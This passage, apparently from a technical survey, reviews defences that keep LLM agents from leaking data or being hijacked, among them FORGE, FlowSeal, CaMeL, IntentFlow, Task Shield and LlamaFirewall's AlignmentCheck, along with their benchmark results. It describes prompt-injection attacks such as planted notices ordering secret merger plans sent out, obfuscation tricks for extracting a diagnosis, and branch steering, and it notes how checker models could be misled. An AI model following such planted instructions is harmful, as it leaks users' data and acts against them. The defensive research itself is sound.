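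For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used two basic checks and two ways of combining them:

- P1* requires the agent to have chosen the tool call in a trusted context. It ignores the labels on the arguments.
- P2* requires every recipient to be in the content's reader set. It also blocks messages that contain an untrusted link.
- P*, the permissive combination, allows a call that passes either check.
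- P**, the restrictive combination, allows only a call that passes both.

The table shows what each permits, assuming the message contains no untrusted link.

| Context | May all recipients read the content? | P1* | P2* | P* | P** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Trusted | No | allow | block | allow | block |
| Untrusted | Yes | block | allow | allow | block |
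| Untrusted | No | block | block | block | block |

Suppose a finance director asks an agent to send unpublished figures to an outside auditor. P* permits this if the context is trusted, whereas P** blocks it even though the director asked for it. P** also catches an agent that mistakenly sends the figures to the wrong person, but P* does not.

Costa and colleagues assigned P* to five tools that send or write things such as e-mails, chat messages and new calendar events. They assigned P1* to 21 others, including tools for payments, password changes and hotel bookings, and P** to one, which adds participants to an existing calendar event. The P1* group also includes tools that share a file or post a web page. Both actions can disclose data, but P1* does not check who could read it.

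A reader check like P2* limits what a prompt injection can achieve but doesn't prevent one. An attacker could still make the agent send people information they are already allowed to read. In AgentDojo, the policies allowed injected instructions to create a calendar event with no participants, and to send Slack messages that contained no links and only information every member of the channel could see. Costa and colleagues didn't count these as successful attacks, although a false message from a coworker's account could do harm without leaking anything.

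### Clearances and toxic flows

Reader sets require the software to know who may see each item. An organization without this information can use coarser rules. Bell and LaPadula's rules compare levels of clearance. A "toxic flow" rule blocks an outgoing message only if both untrusted and sensitive data have influenced it. Microsoft's rule against the GitHub leak is a toxic flow rule.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested both with FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which of them may have influenced which. Its rules are in Datalog, a database query language that can follow a chain of influence of any length. The toxic-flow rule comes down to

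$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a).$$

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through other events, and has a secret if it depends on sensitive input in the same way.

In the test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had an e-mail tool and files at four classification levels, from unclassified to top secret. In the attack scenario, the user asks for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest. The file contains a planted notice, supposedly from management, ordering the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". In the legitimate scenario, the agent summarizes a secret quarterly report and e-mails the summary to a colleague with sufficient clearance.

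Each scenario ran five times in each setup. Without FORGE, the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data, and it sent the merger plans every time. No plans leaked under any of the FORGE rules, and the agent completed the legitimate task in every run.

| Rule | Blocked in attack runs | Blocked in legitimate runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | nothing | nothing | 5.3 s |
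| Bell-LaPadula, agent cleared for top secret | 9 e-mails | nothing | 7.9 s |
| Bell-LaPadula, agent cleared for secret | 9 file listings, 2 e-mails | 5 file listings | 7.6 s |
| Toxic flow | 6 e-mails | nothing | 11.1 s |

In each of the five legitimate runs, an agent with secret clearance began by asking for a list of top-secret files, and the request was blocked. Every run therefore had a false alarm, but the agent still finished the job each time after asking for a list of secret files instead.

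The test doesn't show which type of rule would raise more false alarms in an office, because the only legitimate task was an internal e-mail. In FORGE's version of the Bell-LaPadula rules, the recipient's clearance must be at least as high as the agent's, whatever the agent is sending. An agent cleared for top secret therefore couldn't e-mail an unclassified press release to a journalist. The toxic-flow rule would allow this e-mail as long as the agent hadn't read anything sensitive.

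On the other hand, the toxic-flow rule would miss some leaks that the clearance rules catch. It applies only to external recipients, so the agent could send the merger plans to a colleague who isn't cleared to read them. It would also let the agent send the plans to an outsider by mistake if the agent had read only data from trusted sources.

Palumbo and colleagues also compared two policies on AgentDojo, with the benchmark's GPT-4o agent. The first was Costa and colleagues' policy, without the FIDES planner that hides data. The second was a provenance policy, which checks where each argument of a call came from and whether the user asked for the call's effect. They ran 97 tasks without attacks and 949 with attacks, and repeated the whole set five times. The table shows the results for runs in which the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

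| Policy | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Costa and colleagues' policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks because it doesn't reject a call just because its context contains untrusted text. For example, if the user named the recipient, the policy can allow the message even when the context also includes a stranger's web page. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with no policy.

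### Checking the text before it leaves

The labels on Alex's reply to Marco record what the model has read. They don't show whether the reply reveals any of it, but someone who reads the reply can often tell easily. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) combines cautious labels with a check of what the text reveals, in a defence called FlowSeal.

FlowSeal needs a list of sensitive records, each with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. The owner can compile this list by hand, or software can infer it from contacts and file permissions. When the agent reads an e-mail or document, FlowSeal compares it with the list and notes which records the agent has seen. If the agent later summarizes two records, the summary needs authorization for both.

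Before any outgoing call, FlowSeal checks the destination. It allows messages to people the owner trusts and blocks messages to people on a blacklist. For everyone else, it sends the proposed text and the records the agent has seen to a separate language model. The model returns SAFE if the text reveals nothing from the records and BLOCKED if it quotes, paraphrases, confirms or denies any part of them.

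In Alex's case, Priya's sales figures would be one of the records. "Thursday works" should pass, but "sales were better than we expected" should not. A reader-set rule alone would block both.

Shim and colleagues developed FlowSeal because agents that rely on their own judgment are easy to mislead. In their main example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to find out what it is. An earlier defence, SPR-D2, instructs the agent to check the sender's identity and wait for Mark's consent whenever someone requests information. Three attacks avoid making an obvious request:

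- In a collaborative workspace lure, Emily shares a document with a blank section for Jane's professional notes. The agent fills it in as ordinary teamwork.
- In a semantic obfuscation attack, Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The statements that remain are the true ones.
- In a channel decoupling attack, Emily asks by e-mail for a reply of just "completed", while a shared page asks for the details. The agent doesn't connect the two.

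With SPR-D2, the agent leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items under these attacks, compared with at most 3% under the attacks that SPR's developers had designed. FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across all eight attacks tested, including the three new ones. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent using PrivacyChecker, a defence that asks a language model to look for violations, and none from an agent using FlowSeal.

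The agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with the best competing defence. None of these tasks required sensitive information, so the test shows that FlowSeal rarely interferes with ordinary work but not how it handles authorized releases. The competing defences all relied on prompts, so the test also doesn't compare FlowSeal directly with FIDES. Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but this is incorrect because ordinary software checks FIDES's labels.

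Shim and colleagues prove that no protected content reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. The checker never sees the conversation with the attacker, which makes it harder to mislead than the agent. But it does read the proposed message, and an attacker who can influence that message could include text addressed to the checker. Their threat model excludes prompt injection, so their results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

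FlowSeal also can't protect a record that is missing from the list. A reader-set rule, by contrast, can take an e-mail's readers from its address fields, so no one has to decide in advance that the e-mail is sensitive.

### Rules over database rows

Database software can trace a query result to the exact rows that produced it, and Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, uses this to write rules about how a query may combine data. No software can yet trace a language model's output to the exact parts of the context it used.

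One example is an agent that prepares tax returns from a table of credit card receipts. One rule requires the agent to combine receipts from several users before it releases anything, so that it doesn't reveal any individual's purchases. Another prevents it from inventing expenses by requiring each one it enters to come from a real receipt. A third limits the deduction for a meal to half the price.

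Database researchers describe the origin of a result with a formula. A product means that the result needed both rows, and a sum means that each row or combination contributed. If a query matches row *t* with rows *s*₁ and *s*₂ and adds up the results, the origin is

$$t \cdot s_1 + t \cdot s_2 = t \cdot (s_1 + s_2).$$

The two sides are equal, but four rows appear on the left side and three on the right. Databases rearrange queries to run faster, so a rule that counted the rows in the formula might allow a query one time and block it the next. To avoid this, Summers always applies rules to the expanded form, which here is the list (*t s*₁, *t s*₂).

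Exact origins allow narrow exceptions to the reader-set rule. Suppose that only human resources and the employee concerned may see each salary, and a manager asks for the average salary of a ten-person team. The intersection of the ten reader sets contains only human resources, so the reader-set rule blocks the answer. A rule over rows could allow any average of at least three people's salaries. Summers cites a US federal standard that sets this minimum for public reports.

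Passant, the software that enforces these rules, rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule as it computes the answer. Earlier systems recorded the full origin of every result, which Summers reports could slow a query by between 20% and a factor of 10,000. Passant added almost no time on five databases. In a comparison with language models that received the query and the first 100 rows of its result, Passant was correct and ran orders of magnitude faster. That comparison used simple rules about averages and similar statistics, which suit a database much better than a language model.

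Passant works only on queries where adding data can't remove a result, so it excludes those that look for rows missing from a table. It also checks each query separately, so someone could ask for the average salary of all ten employees and then the average of nine of them. Both queries satisfy the minimum of three, but together they reveal the tenth person's salary. Summers leaves rules about sequences of queries to future work.

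The exact record also ends when the answer enters a model's context. The database records which salaries went into the average, but it can't record whether the agent's next e-mail depends on that average.

### Permitted but inappropriate

All these rules treat permission to read something as the main test of whether the agent may send it. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is instead appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms people share it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

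A reader set specifies only who may receive information. Suppose a manager can open an employee's calendar, which includes a medical appointment. The manager asks the employee's agent whether she is free on Tuesday, and the agent replies that she is seeing a doctor about her new medication. The rule allows this reply because the manager is in the calendar's reader set, even though the manager asked only about her availability and had no need to know about her health.

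The rule can also block sharing that the sender wants. Priya writes to Alex, "Please tell Marco I'll be ten minutes late." The e-mail's label takes its reader set from the address fields, so it lists only Alex and Priya and doesn't record her request. The rule therefore stops Alex's agent from passing the message on to Marco, even though Priya asked Alex to tell him.

Asking the model to judge what is appropriate isn't enough to prevent leaks. According to Shim and colleagues, PrivacyLens found that models that recognize a privacy norm when asked about it may still break it when they act. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these leaks but didn't eliminate them, even in the most capable models of the time.

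A rule can specify more of the norm than the recipient's name. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents that can serve several people from one shared memory. They split an agent into four with separate memories, one for the user's private life and one each for the manager, the project team and an outside client. They allowed four of the twelve possible ways for one agent to question another.

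In the demonstration, the manager's agent asks the private agent whether the user is free that week. The private agent's first draft mentions medical appointments, a dinner with parents and stress over a failed pitch. A Datalog rule uses a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for the user's absence, and blocks the draft because it gives them. The private agent then rewrites the draft without access to the original records, so it can't look up new details. The final answer gives only the times when the user is unavailable.

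This rule allows the useful part of the answer, whereas banning the manager's agent from seeing private data would have blocked all of it. But Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rule by hand for this deployment, and it applies only to reasons for being unavailable, so a question about expenses or travel would need another rule. They also warn that the checking model might miss a cleverly worded reference to a doctor's appointment, and they haven't measured how often this would happen when someone is trying to evade the check.

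## Writing rules that hold an agent to the user's request

An agent can do something the user never asked for without leaking any data. Policies usually try to catch this with integrity labels. Costa and colleagues' rule P1*, for example, allows a payment only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. Such a rule uses trust as a proxy for the user's intent, so it can allow an action the user didn't want if the agent chose it without untrusted influence, and block one the user did want if untrusted data influenced the choice.

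### Where trust and intent come apart

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Complete my to-do list tasks." The to-do tool returns two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. The user's request mentions neither, so the agent has to let outside data decide which tools it calls. A rule that treats the list as untrusted will block the payment, which is a false alarm. The AgentDojo banking tasks with instructions in a file failed for the same reason.

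A check can also miss a real deviation. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "Send the Q3 summary to my manager." The manager's address is manager@company.com, but the agent picks legal-team@company.com from the company directory. Nobody has planted an instruction, and the directory is a trusted source, so an integrity rule allows the e-mail. A reader-set rule also allows it if the legal team may read the summary. The paper calls a value like this address trusted-but-unauthorized. Such a value can come from an outdated directory, an old e-mail thread or a document that an insider planted.

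Integrity labels record only influence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a definition that tries to separate the two:

$$\bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y) \mid o] - \Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y) \mid o_0]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad L(o) = L(o_0).$$

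Here *o* is outside data that an attacker has chosen, *o*₀ is a harmless version of it, and *Y* is the agent's output. Bad(*Y*) means the output breaks the policy, and *L* selects the information the agent may legitimately use. The attacker's version may raise the probability of a violation by at most ε. For the to-do list, *L* would include the listed tasks but not a hidden instruction in the footer.

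This definition allows useful dependence on outside data, but somebody still has to choose *L* and Bad for each request. It also varies only the untrusted data, so it doesn't cover the wrong address from the directory. To capture what the user authorized, developers have used a plan written before the agent reads any data, a list of permitted argument values, or the judgment of a second model.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads any data

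Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took the planning approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced the CaMeL system. As *SPA* describes it, a privileged model translates the user's request into a program that calls the tools. A quarantined model interprets the tools' results but can't change the program. The privileged model never sees those results, so an instruction planted in them can't add a step to the program.

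For the Q3 summary, the program might find the file, look up the manager's address and send the e-mail. If the file contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the program doesn't carry it out because it has no step for that. FIDES, by contrast, returns to its planner after each tool result.

A fixed plan doesn't guarantee that the values in it are right. If the program takes the manager's address from a recent e-mail, someone who forges that e-mail can choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that uses these records, and might, for example, require a recipient's address to come from a trusted source. *SPA* notes that the guarantee depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

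Two groups with competing systems have measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports a utility of 48% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 69% for the paper's own system. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks on the three strongest models tested, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. Developers tend to know their own system better than a competitor's, so these comparisons may understate what CaMeL can do.

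Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't predict which window will appear next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write branches for different situations, including ways to recover from errors. On 60 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, with five attempts at each, the system completed 65.0%, 66.7% or 68.3%, depending on which model read the screen. The small differences suggest that success depended mainly on the plan.

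But an attacker who controls a web page might be able to change what it shows so that the program takes the wrong branch, even though they can't add a step to the program. This is called branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which combines five candidate plans into a single branching program before the agent starts. COBRA completed 133 of 361 tasks with GPT-5 as the planner and a small model reading the screen, while the small model alone completed 85. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of COBRA's design from GPT-5's extra ability. On 86 tasks that allow a closer comparison, COBRA completed 36 and an earlier two-model system by Foerster and colleagues completed 22.

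### Plans for agents that remember

SPA extends the fixed plan to agents that keep results from one request to the next. Suppose on Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice, the hidden instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan is right, the agent can send the money to the attacker's account.

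SPA handles each request in four steps:

1. The planner receives the request, the available tools and a description of each stored result. It learns that an invoice exists and which fields it has, but doesn't see the account number.
2. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language. Each step can fetch a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model read some text, show something to the user, branch or repeat.
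3. A checker follows the labels through the plan and compares them with what each tool may receive. If a tool call breaks the policy, SPA ends the request. It never asks the planner for a corrected version, because a planner that could retry might keep changing an unsafe plan until it passed.
4. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written, and SPA stores the results with their labels.

On Tuesday, the stored account number is still untrusted, so the checker blocks any payment whose destination depends on it. This stops the attacker, but it would also stop the user from paying a genuine invoice.

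*SPA* reports tests with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five successive requests.

| Setup | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One request, fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request, fixed plan and label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, fixed plan only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, fixed plan and label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

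In the single-request tests, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four attacks. Adding the label checks stopped those four too, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The checks rejected the plan in about 53% of all runs, usually because it passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. In the multi-request tests, the benchmark counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

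Most of the protection here came from fixing the plan, and the integrity labels added many false alarms. However, these attacks mostly plant instructions in tool results. They rarely test the danger in the Acme example, where the plan is right but a stored value is wrong, so these results probably understate what the labels contribute.

Hiding stored values from the planner reduced task completion only slightly. SPA completed 65.9% of the tasks when it showed the planner these values and switched off the label checks, 3.4 percentage points more than when it hid them. SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions, which an attacker might have written. In that mode, about three quarters of the runs failed because SPA couldn't match the tools in the plan to installed ones.

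A fixed plan doesn't solve either of the opening problems. The planner can write a step that reads the to-do list, but it can't write a step that pays the electricity bill listed there, because the plan is fixed before the agent reads the list. A step that carried out whatever each item said would let anyone who can edit the list control the agent. In the Q3 example, if the directory returns the wrong address for the manager, a plan that looks up the address there will use it.

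### Checking where each argument came from

Other systems let the agent plan as it goes, and they check the tool calls it proposes. When an agent e-mails someone a summary of a web page, the page should determine the e-mail's text but not its recipient. Fan and colleagues prove that any check that treats all of a call's arguments alike must, in some settings, either block legitimate calls of this kind or let a planted instruction change the recipient.

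They aren't quite accurate in including FIDES and CaMeL among such checks. According to *SPA*, FIDES also checks the labels of individual arguments, and a CaMeL policy can require a particular argument to come from a trusted source.

PACT, a system proposed by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument one of six roles: target (a destination, such as a recipient or web address), command, credential, content, selector (which picks out an object) or control (which changes how a tool behaves). It then sets a minimum level of trust for each role. For example, a recipient has to come from the user or a trusted constant, while the text of an e-mail may come from anywhere.

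PACT made no errors in the diagnostic tests when it was given the correct origin of every value. On 20 real tools, it inferred 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins correctly. It treats doubtful values as less trusted, so many of these mistakes cause false alarms.

In AuthGraph, the system from Wang and colleagues, a planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools specifies which tools the agent should call and which tool each important argument should come from. AuthGraph then compares the agent's actual calls with this specification.

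Suppose a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to the calendar. An attacker has added a fake offer to a hotel listing, with the flight code EVIL-123 and a link to "verify" it. The specification requires the flight code to come from the flight search. When the agent tries to open the link, AuthGraph blocks the call because it is unrelated to the booking. When the agent tries to book EVIL-123, AuthGraph blocks the booking because the code isn't in the flight search results. It allows an unplanned calendar check as a reasonable extra step. Integrity labels couldn't distinguish the fake flight code from a real one, because flight listings and hotel listings both come from external sources.

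On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of the tasks. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 2%, and the agent completed 51% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues exclude requests such as "do what the email says" and attacks that poison the source a value is supposed to come from. AuthGraph would therefore not block a fake flight in the flight search results.

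Ameur and colleagues point out that a check on sources will accept the legal team's address if the specification allows recipients to come from the directory.

### Comparing each argument with an intent contract

Ameur and colleagues developed IntentFlow, which sits between the agent's planner and the tools. It allows an important tool argument only if the user authorized its value and the value's source is acceptable.

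IntentFlow first turns the request into an intent contract, a structured list of the action and the recipients, files, services, participants, dates or queries that the user authorized. GPT-4o-mini drafts the contract, and ordinary software then puts dates, lists and database queries into a standard form. For "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", the contract lists the e-mail tool and the recipient manager@company.com.

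The request doesn't contain that address, so IntentFlow gets it from an alias directory that the researchers compiled by hand. The directory links 77 phrases, such as "my manager", to 15 entries. A similar registry links 46 names to 11 endpoints, the network addresses of services that an agent can query.

A table lists the role of every argument. An argument is authority-bearing if changing it could change who or what the call reaches, or whose authority the call uses.

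| Tool | Authority-bearing arguments | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Send an e-mail | recipient, attachment | subject, body |
| Create a calendar event | participants | date, description |
| Write a file | path | content |
| Run a database query | endpoint | query |

When the agent proposes a call, IntentFlow does the following:

1. It looks up each argument's role and standardizes the value, for example by removing invisible characters and replacing letters that only look like ordinary ones.
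2. It searches for the value in the request and in the documents the agent has read. It then labels the value as coming from the user, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture or an unknown source. A list of recipients gets the label of its least trusted member.
3. It compares the value with the contract and the label with the rules for that role.
4. It allows the call, rewrites part of its content, asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. The strictest result for any argument decides what happens to the whole call.
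5. Just before the tool runs, it checks that nothing has changed the call since the decision.

In the researchers' notation, an argument *a* with value *v* is safe if

$$\mathrm{IntentAuthorizes}(v, a, I) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{ProvenanceAllowed}(v, \mathrm{role}(a), P),$$

where *I* is the contract and *P* the provenance policy. If the agent sends the Q3 summary to manager@company.com, both conditions hold. If it copies attacker@evil.io from a web page, both fail. The legal team's address has an acceptable source but isn't in the contract, so IntentFlow blocks it.

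The stricter rules apply only to authority-bearing arguments, such as the recipient of an e-mail. The contract can name the manager as the recipient, but the text of the e-mail may come from any document the agent has read. If that document is confidential, only a rule against leaks can stop the agent from including its contents.

### How IntentFlow performed

Ameur and colleagues wrote 200 attacks that each corrupt an argument of a proposed call. Each attack has a benign twin, a matching legitimate task. The table shows how many attacks and how many twins ran under different checks.

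| Check | Attacks that ran | Benign twins that ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Action matches the request | 100% | 100% |
| Provenance only | 50.5% | 100% |
| Recipients, participants, paths and endpoints match the contract | 37.0% | 100% |
| IntentFlow without the endpoint registry and query checks | 24.0% | 100% |
| Full IntentFlow | 12.0% | 100% |

Checking only the action stopped none of the attacks, because the agent used the right tool in every one. If the user asked for an e-mail, an agent that sends one passes this check, whoever the recipient is.

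Full IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments and all 34 on database queries. It allowed 24 of the 32 attacks on content, including every attack on an e-mail's subject. An attacker could therefore still get a phishing message sent to the user's intended recipient. The overall attack success rate of 12.0% depends on how many content attacks the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how often IntentFlow would fail in practice.

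Intent accounted for most of the blocked attacks. Without it, 101 attacks succeeded. Matching only the four kinds of argument in the table left 74 successful attacks. Query checks blocked another 34, and checks on attachments and event dates blocked 16 more, leaving 24. Provenance can therefore account for at most 16 blocks.

The benign twins caused no false alarms, but they closely resemble the attacks except for the corrupted value. IntentFlow blocked four of 50 separate tasks that the researchers designed to be hard to recognize as legitimate. Provenance alone also blocked four, so adding intent didn't increase the false-alarm rate in this test.

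A separate set of 50 attacks used trusted but unauthorized values, such as the legal team's address. Checking provenance alone allowed all 50 attacks. IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks in the set. A simplified version of CaMeL's check, which requires each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked every attack, but it rejected 16 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or service by another name.

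Without the endpoint registry, IntentFlow allowed all ten attacks that replaced an endpoint. It had no correct address to compare against, so it relied on provenance, and the source was trusted.

The registry also caused the most serious false alarms. In a further test of 30 attacks and 30 legitimate requests involving endpoints, IntentFlow blocked every attack but allowed only 14 of the legitimate requests. A version that allowed calls when it couldn't resolve the endpoint still ran only 14 legitimate requests and let five attacks through. When IntentFlow instead asked the user in doubtful cases, it allowed 28 legitimate requests and still blocked every attack.

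That last result assumes the user always answers correctly, and about half of the legitimate requests needed confirmation. In the test with trusted-but-unauthorized values, the version that asks the user for confirmation did so for 40 of the 50 attacks. A user who sees a familiar company address in the confirmation box might well approve it.

The researchers also adapted 20 attacks and 20 legitimate tasks from AgentDojo. IntentFlow blocked all the attacks, but it wrongly blocked five of the legitimate tasks because its registry had different addresses for those services than the tasks did. In a test with a live planner, GPT-4o-mini proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks. IntentFlow blocked all 17 and allowed 48 of 50 legitimate tasks.

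### What IntentFlow has to be told

In these tests, the researchers supplied correct intent contracts, so IntentFlow only had to compare the agent's chosen recipient with the right one. In real use, the software would have to extract the right recipient from the user's words. Ameur and colleagues repeated the 200 attacks and their twins with contracts written by GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 400 decisions changed. They take this as a sign that the requests were easy to interpret and don't claim that the extraction is accurate.

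They also told IntentFlow which documents contained an injection, except in the test of trusted-but-unauthorized values, where every document was trusted. A deployed system would need to infer which documents contain one. It might also have to infer the arguments' roles, since most tools don't declare them. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, the researchers' method for inferring roles missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. IntentFlow doesn't apply the strict check to missed arguments, so more attacks would get through. The researchers haven't yet tested the whole system with inferred contracts and roles.

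IntentFlow catches the wrong entry in the company directory because a second, hand-made alias directory has the right one. If the user gets a new manager and nobody updates the alias directory, IntentFlow will approve the old manager's address and block the new one unless the user types it. Maintaining the alias directory is practical for 15 entries, but harder for an organization with thousands of employees, some of whom share a first name.

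IntentFlow also accepts any value that appears in the request, even as part of a longer value. A request that contains manager@company.com therefore authorizes ager@company.com too. In a test of 42 attacks written to get around the defence, 4 succeeded, all by hiding an address or instruction in a content field. The researchers knew about these attacks when they designed the defence, so new ones might succeed more often.

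The comparisons with other systems are rough because the researchers rewrote those systems as simple checks without their language models. They don't rank the systems. Their version of Task Shield allowed 89% of the main attacks, but this is weak evidence about the real one, which uses a language model to compare each action with the request.

### Asking a model whether a step serves the request

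Task Shield, from Jia and colleagues, uses a language model to extract instructions from every message in the conversation, and treats the user's instructions as tasks. It then checks, without needing a list of authorized values, whether each of the agent's planned steps and tool calls, and each instruction in a tool's output, contributes to at least one of those tasks.

The model gives each instruction *e* a score between 0 and 1 for each user task *t*, and Task Shield adds up the scores:

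$$C(e) = \sum_{t} c(e, t).$$

Task Shield flags an instruction if its total score for contributing to the user's tasks is zero. If a user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high because the booking depends on it. If a user asks the agent to share the project budget, searching recent files gets a medium score because the budget may not be among them. When Task Shield flags a tool call, it stops the call, explains the problem to the agent and repeats the user's tasks.

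Task Shield should allow the agent to pay the electricity bill because this helps complete the to-do list. It can also catch an attack that looks harmless. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to prepare a dish on a menu, and a planted note tells the agent to give instructions and costs for every dish. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions might miss the note, but Task Shield can flag it because the extra dishes don't help answer the user's question.

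On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 2.1%. Without attacks, the agent completed 73.2% of the tasks, up from 69.1% with no defence. False alarms would normally lower this figure. The reminders may explain the increase, because just repeating the user's request raised completion to 84.5%, although it still let 27.8% of attacks succeed. Each task ran only once, so the 4.1-point increase could also be due to chance.

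An action can contribute to a task without being authorized. If someone else can edit the to-do list and adds "transfer $500 to this account", the transfer contributes to completing the list. Buying a blender that exceeds the budget still contributes to a request to stock the kitchen. Task Shield flags only a total contribution of zero, so even a slight contribution passes.

The scoring model also reads the tools' outputs, so an attacker can write text intended to mislead it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to Task Shield might succeed, but didn't test any.

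AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall defences (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), reduces this risk by withholding tool outputs from the judge. After each action, the judge, a language model, receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. It then decides whether the latest action pursues a different goal from the user's.

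In one test, a user asked an agent to buy Halloween costumes and other items. A search result contained the planted words "I want to start over", followed by a request to list saved apartments. The agent concluded that the user had changed their mind, so it requested the list. The judge compared this action with the original shopping request and flagged it. An injection can still reach the judge if the agent repeats it in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues suggest scanning the reasoning before the judge reads it.

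The judge is instructed to flag only actions that are clearly unrelated to the request and, when in doubt, to assume that an action is aligned. This should reduce false alarms. In Meta's own tests, the best models flagged under 4% of legitimate runs and caught over 80% of hijacked ones.

But without tool outputs, the judge can't check facts that the agent found while working. In another test, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened one of the sites and then a third that the user hadn't mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged the visit. This was an attack, but the action would have looked the same to the judge if one of the people had moved their site and left a link to the new address.

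The Q3 summary causes the opposite error. Sending it to legal-team@company.com is closely related to the request, and nothing in the request shows that the address is wrong, so a judge that follows its instructions should allow the e-mail. To catch the mistake, it would need to know who the user's manager is, which IntentFlow looks up in its hand-made directory.

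## Writing rules for each agent's role

A rule about roles compares an agent's actions with the part of the work its designers assigned to it, regardless of what the user asked for. In the earlier example of the office invitations, the e-mail agent broke such a rule by searching the staff database itself.

### A role as four lists

For software to check an agent's role, the role must list which sources the agent may read, which sinks it may use, which agents it may instruct and whose instructions it may accept. A job description such as "handles outgoing mail" isn't enough.

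The table gives such roles for a workflow that sends invitations to staff events. The workflow is invented for illustration.

| Agent | May read | May use | May instruct | May accept instructions from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the user's request | no tools | data reader, mail sender | the user |
| Data reader | the staff database | no sinks | nobody | the planner |
| Mail sender | replies to its e-mails | the send tool | nobody | the planner |

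Each agent may also return results to whoever instructed it.

Suppose the user wants to invite the design team to a training day. The planner tells the data reader to find the team's addresses, and the data reader returns nine of them. The planner then tells the mail sender to invite those nine people. The table permits every step, so the checker lets the run finish.

Suppose one of the replies contains a prompt injection asking for the team's salaries. The mail sender reads it and tells the data reader to look them up. The mail sender isn't allowed to instruct any agent, and the data reader accepts instructions only from the planner, so the checker stops the message before the data reader opens the database.

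Real agents write to each other in ordinary language, which makes the table harder to enforce. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) points out that a message between agents can carry data and control the receiver's behaviour at the same time. For example, the mail sender might report to the planner that eight people have accepted and that the ninth needs the salary list before she can decide. The table allows this message because it is formally a result.

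### The confused deputy

If the planner acts on that report, it tells the data reader to fetch the salaries and the mail sender to send them. These calls are all in the table, because the planner may instruct both agents, the data reader may search the database, and the mail sender may send e-mails. Yet the mail sender has obtained staff records it has no permission to read.

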